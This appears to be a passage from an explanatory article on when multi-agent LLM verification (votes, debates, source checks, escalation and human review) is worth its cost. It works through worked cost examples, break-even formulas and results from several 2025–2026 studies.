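Different information seems to help more than different roles. In Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the winning bots used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, and the other bots used 1.0. No single search provider gave a consistent advantage. Most winners also pooled several forecasts, but they adjusted the results afterwards, so pooling alone may not explain their success. The link between using more sources and winning is only a correlation, and people who build better bots may also be more careful in other ways. But it fits the fact-checking study, in which agents with different roles and the same evidence did no better than a vote. The hidden-profile groups suggest that the information also has to reach whoever makes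 the decision, which is easier when one bot reads two sources than when two agents read one each.

The way a panel combines its members' work also has to suit the task. Forecasts are probabilities, so averaging one bot's 80% with another's 60% can produce a better forecast than either. Bug reports and criticisms of a paper can go into a shared list, which keeps problems that only one agent found, as long as something then removes the false ones. But a vote on whether to accept a paper reduces each reviewer's findings to one of two answers, so seven reviewers who missed a fatal flaw outvote the one who noticed it.

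## When is a more reliable verdict worth the extra cost?

Extra checking is worthwhile when the harm from the errors it prevents outweighs the money and time it takes and the harm from any new errors it introduces. A single call can be the best choice when mistakes do little harm, even if a panel would be more accurate. When mistakes are serious, a developer can use a cheap method to judge every case and spend more only on the risky ones. That works only if the system can identify the risky cases, and agreement among the judges is a poor guide to which cases those are.

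### What it costs to prevent an error

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 claims like the one about the drug trial, and 100 of them are wrong. One judge costs 5 cents per claim and misses 20 of the wrong claims. A panel of nine judges costs 45 cents per claim and misses 15, a small improvement because the judges make many of the same mistakes. The panel costs $400 more and catches five more wrong claims, which is $80 for each one. It is worth the extra cost only if missing a wrong claim costs the publisher more than $80.

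This break-even point depends heavily on how many claims are wrong. The table keeps the miss rates at 20% and 15%. The last column assumes that the panel rejects an extra 1% of the correct claims and each of these rejections costs $10 in staff time.

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Extra errors caught | Break-even cost of a missed error | Break-even with extra false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | $800 | $998 |
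| 50 | 2.5 | $160 | $198 |
| 100 | 5 | $80 | $98 |
| 500 | 25 | $16 | $18 |

If each false rejection cost $100 instead of $10, the break-even point with 100 wrong claims would rise to $260. At that price, if the panel rejected 1% fewer right claims, it would save $900 and pay for itself even if missed errors cost nothing.

In general, extra checking pays when

*w*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)*A* − (1 − *w*)(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*R* > *c*

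Here *w* is the share of cases that are wrong, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the false acceptance rates before and after the change, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the false rejection rates. *A* and *R* are the losses from each kind of error, and *c* is the added cost per case.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) offers a way to estimate these losses. It defines the price of an error as the amount of money the organisation using the model would consider equivalent to it, and the price of delay as what the user would pay to save one second. If the user would pay one cent per second, a debate that takes 40 seconds longer than a vote costs another 40 cents. Voting avoids most of the cost of delay if the votes run in parallel, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) points out.

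Computation can be very cheap. In May 2026, Hu and colleagues compared single answers, votes and debates on small models. Answering 1,000 questions with long source texts cost $0.44 with one call to Llama, $1.33 with three votes and $3.19 with a debate. At those prices, preventing one $3 error per 1,000 questions would cover the extra cost of debate. But on grade-school maths, the same debate was much less accurate than the vote, so it would not be worth using there, however much an error cost.

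Methods also differ in how many extra tokens they use for each additional right answer. Based on the figures that Hao and colleagues report for GPT-4o, five agents that answered again without communicating used about 170,000 extra tokens for each right answer they gained over a single call. Agents that read one another's reasons used about 285,000.

### Why production tasks need a different rule

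For production tasks, the main question is whether agents can divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams and the single agents had the same total budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software simply joined their outputs. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. The table shows average success rates for these two.

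| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Financial analysis gained most from using several agents because the work divides into separate parts. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Planning in Minecraft lost most because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages about facts that any agent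 could see immediately.

Agents that discussed their work as peers did best on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), but the gains were small. Kim and colleagues' most robust statistical result was that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is not a strict cutoff. Peer discussion helped with office tasks even though one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and a coordinator made command-line work worse even though one agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and layout.

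Errors spread differently in each layout. Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The factor was 4.4 with a coordinator, 7.8 with peer discussion and 17.2 for separate agents, whose mistakes went straight into the combined output. Measured by failed tasks instead of extra work, the factors were only about 1.1 to 1.3. The work-based factors did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other features of each layout.

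The poor results for separate agents also aren't evidence against an independent vote, because nobody counted votes or compared answers.

Measures of efficiency from software projects don't show whether another judge is worth adding, either. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. That can help someone plan a software project, but an eighth judge is worth adding only if it prevents enough errors.

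### Starting cheaply and escalating

Suppose the publisher uses one judge for all 1,000 claims and sends only 250 of them to the other eight judges. The extra cost falls from $400 to $100. If those 250 claims include three of the five errors that the full panel would have caught, each prevented error costs $33 instead of $80. If the publisher picks the 250 claims at random, they will include 1.25 of the five errors on average, and the cost per prevented error will still be $80. Escalation therefore lowers the cost per prevented error only if the signal that triggers it identifies errors better than chance.

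*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses confidence to limit debate to uncertain questions. It proves a minimum gain over a single leading agent, and this minimum grows with the share of uncertain questions. However, debate won't necessarily produce the correct answer to a question on which a model is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues tested this difference directly. They took three votes on each of 300 questions that required combining several facts, then checked where a debate would have changed the result. These are the figures for Llama:

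| First three votes | Questions | Errors debate corrected | Right answers debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differed, debate spoiled only two right answers, partly because the vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions. But 31 of the 47 errors that debate corrected were on questions where at least two votes agreed, including 17 where all three did. Using debate only when all three votes differed would therefore have spoiled few right answers, but it would have missed most of the corrections.

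A rule that held a debate only when all three votes differed scored 45.0%, compared with 40.3% for always voting and 43.7% for always debating. It cost about half as much as always debating, but its lead in score over that method could be due to chance. Choosing perfectly between the vote and the debate on each question would have scored 56.0%. Classifiers that also considered the length of the question and its source text did no better than the rule, though 300 questions may be too few to train them.

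Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to criticise its unanimous answers and then change or keep them. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. They had required it to give a reason why each answer might be wrong, which may have pushed it towards changing them. Because Llama changed every answer, its decisions couldn't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Why agreement is a poor reason to skip a check

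Because judges share errors, a system that checks only disagreements will never check a claim that fooled every judge.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, propose a way to test a panel for this problem before relying on its agreement. A developer gives the panel claims known to be false and measures whether the judges tend to accept the same ones, and whether all of them accept a false claim more often than independent judges would. If both measures exceed set thresholds and chance is an unlikely explanation, the panel counts as high risk. From then on, any claim a majority accepts goes back to the same judges along with a trusted source. Claims the majority rejects stay rejected.

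Zhou and Lin tried this with three small models and short factual claims, half of them made false by changing a number. The judges first saw each claim without any evidence. The table shows the calls made with a source, for 300 claims.

| What gets checked against a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Calls with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Claims on which judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
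| Claims the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Everything | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking disagreements took nearly as many calls as checking accepted claims, yet a fifth of the false claims still got through, all of them accepted by all three judges. Larger models did not solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 (21 unanimously), compared with 40 (10 unanimously) for the small panel.

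The improvement in the table comes entirely from checking accepted claims against evidence. For a high-risk panel, JuryProbe checks every accepted claim, which a developer could do without it. Its test only determines whether to do this checking. The test found checking unnecessary in every trial only for an artificial set of claims with obvious internal contradictions, so it has not yet been shown to identify a safe panel on ordinary claims. A panel can also become unsafe when the claims change. When the false claims in the artificial set were replaced with ones containing altered numbers, a panel that had passed the test accepted 42.9% of the new false claims.

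The perfect scores in the table are a best case, because each trusted source directly contradicted the altered number. When a basic keyword search supplied the sources for scientific claims, false acceptances still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the panel accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 59.5%. For the claims with internal contradictions, checking everything against a source raised false acceptances from 1.3% to 13.8%, because the sources didn't mention the contradictory part.

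The cost of a source determines whether the publisher should check every claim, only the accepted ones, or none. Suppose half the claims are false, accepting a true one is worth $10, and accepting a false one costs $100. With the rates in the table, the publisher should check every claim if a source costs less than about $4, only the accepted claims if it costs between about $4 and $42, and none if it costs more. If only 10% of claims are false and the acceptance rates stay the same, the publisher should check every claim if a source costs less than about $8 and none otherwise.

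Agreement can still be useful when the judges are usually right. In *ARMOR-MAD* (2026), different models answer separately and debate only if they disagree. The answers they agreed on were right 99.4% of the time on grade-school maths and 91.2% of the time on difficult competition problems. Token use fell by only about 10% on the competition problems, because most of them went to debate anyway.

### Stopping a vote early

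A system can save calls without losing accuracy by stopping a vote once the result can't change. If five of nine judges agree, the other four can't outvote them. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EMS* with nine different models on six benchmarks. Stopping at five matching answers gave the same 86.38% accuracy as the full vote but took an average of 6.52 calls instead of nine when the models were called in random order. Starting with the models that had most often agreed with past majorities reduced the average to 6.10. Using only five randomly chosen models lowered accuracy to 84.37%.

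In the publisher's example, using an average of 6.52 judges would cost about 33 cents per claim instead of 45, and the break-even cost of a missed error would fall from $80 to about $55. But verdicts would take longer, because some judges can't start until others finish. Liu and colleagues reduce the delay by starting with five judges and adding more one at a time only if those five disagree.

Similar rules exist for repeated samples from one model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) lists several, including the Martingale Majority Certificate, a statistical test for deciding when to stop sampling. Such a test can show which answer the model gives most often, but not whether that answer is right.

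Sakai and colleagues also found a way to get slightly higher accuracy from samples that a developer has already generated. They divided 128 answers from a very small model into 16 groups, gave more weight to groups whose members agreed, and passed the remaining weight to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy rose from 40.7% with a majority vote to 42.2%.

### When to hand a case to a person

A person should review a verdict when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $20, a wrong verdict costs $500, and the reviewer corrects 90% of wrong verdicts, review saves money on average when the chance of an error is above about 4.4%, since 0.044 × 0.9 × $500 is about $20.

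Estimating that chance is difficult because models' stated confidence can be misleading. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, adjust for this using questions with known answers. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds and give a probability for every option, and software averages their probabilities. On the known questions, the developer finds a cutoff low enough that the right answer's average probability reaches it about 95% of the time. For a new question, every option that reaches the cutoff goes on a shortlist. If the shortlist has exactly one option, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person decides.

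This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the shortlist will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, provided the new questions resemble the known ones. Shortlists with only one option may be right less often than that. The guarantee applies only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

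Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 academic questions. After debate, the models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 of them and on the right answer to 3,434. The shortlist had more than one option for 81.9% of the wrong verdicts and 31.9% of the right ones. A reviewer who checked only the unanimous verdicts with more than one option on the shortlist would read about 1,575 to find 480 errors, or 3.3 for each error. At $20 per review, each error found would cost about $66.

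About 30% of the flagged verdicts were wrong, compared with about 4.3% of the remaining unanimous verdicts. At the prices above, the publisher would send the flagged verdicts to a person and could just about justify accepting the rest. Across all unanimous verdicts, 14.6% were wrong, so without the shortlist it would have been worth paying a person to review every one.

A much simpler rule did about as well. It sent the reviewer every verdict whose top option had an average probability below 95%, which caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous verdicts and flagged 26.8% of the right ones, or about three reviews per error. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer. The shortlist is less useful for a yes-or-no question like the one about the drug trial, where listing both options shows only that the verdict is uncertain.

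Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In law, the method sent almost everything to a person, including 95.9% of the correct unanimous verdicts. In mathematics, it caught only 4 of the 35 wrong unanimous verdicts. The models were already right on about 95% of the mathematics questions, so the system could meet its 95% target while accepting nearly all of their errors.

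Some cases should go to a person however confident the models are. If a verdict depends on a fact that none of the models can obtain, such as unpublished trial data, more votes won't supply it. If the verdict depends on how much risk an organisation will accept, someone with the authority to make that choice should decide.

A person should also review a random sample of the verdicts the system would otherwise accept, because how often all the judges are wrong can't be measured from their disagreement. If 60 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts all prove right, an error rate above 5% among unanimous verdicts is unlikely.

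### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods for a single verdict. Software checks generally provide the strongest evidence, but only for the part of the question they test.

| Method | Calls needed | New information | Typical failure | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | None | An error that nothing reveals | Low-cost mistakes |
| Independent vote | One per judge, fewer with early stopping | None | All judges make the same mistake | Questions with many possible wrong answers, or no known best judge |
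| Peer debate | 9 for three agents and two revisions | None, unless agents have different material | Agents adopt a wrong majority's answer | Strong models that can recognise a good objection |
| Self-reflection | 3 for one revision | None | The model changes a right answer | Format, missing items and answers that are easy to check |
| Critic and judge | 3 | Specific objections, and new facts if the critic has more material | The judge repeats the critic's mistake | Cases where the critic is better than the judge at finding errors |
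| Software check | 1, plus the test or proof check | The result of running it | It tests the wrong thing | Code, calculations and formal proofs |
| Source check | 2 or more, plus a search | Evidence from the source | The source is incomplete or irrelevant | Factual claims |
| Human review | 1 or more, plus the person's time | Outside knowledge and context | High cost, and persuasion by a wrong argument | Expensive errors, missing facts and choices about values |

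A developer who uses debate has to choose between adding agents and adding rounds. *L-MAD* (2026) tested both on legal reasoning with a small Qwen model, using two to five agents and one to five rounds. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell with more rounds, perhaps because the agents kept criticising arguments that were already sound.
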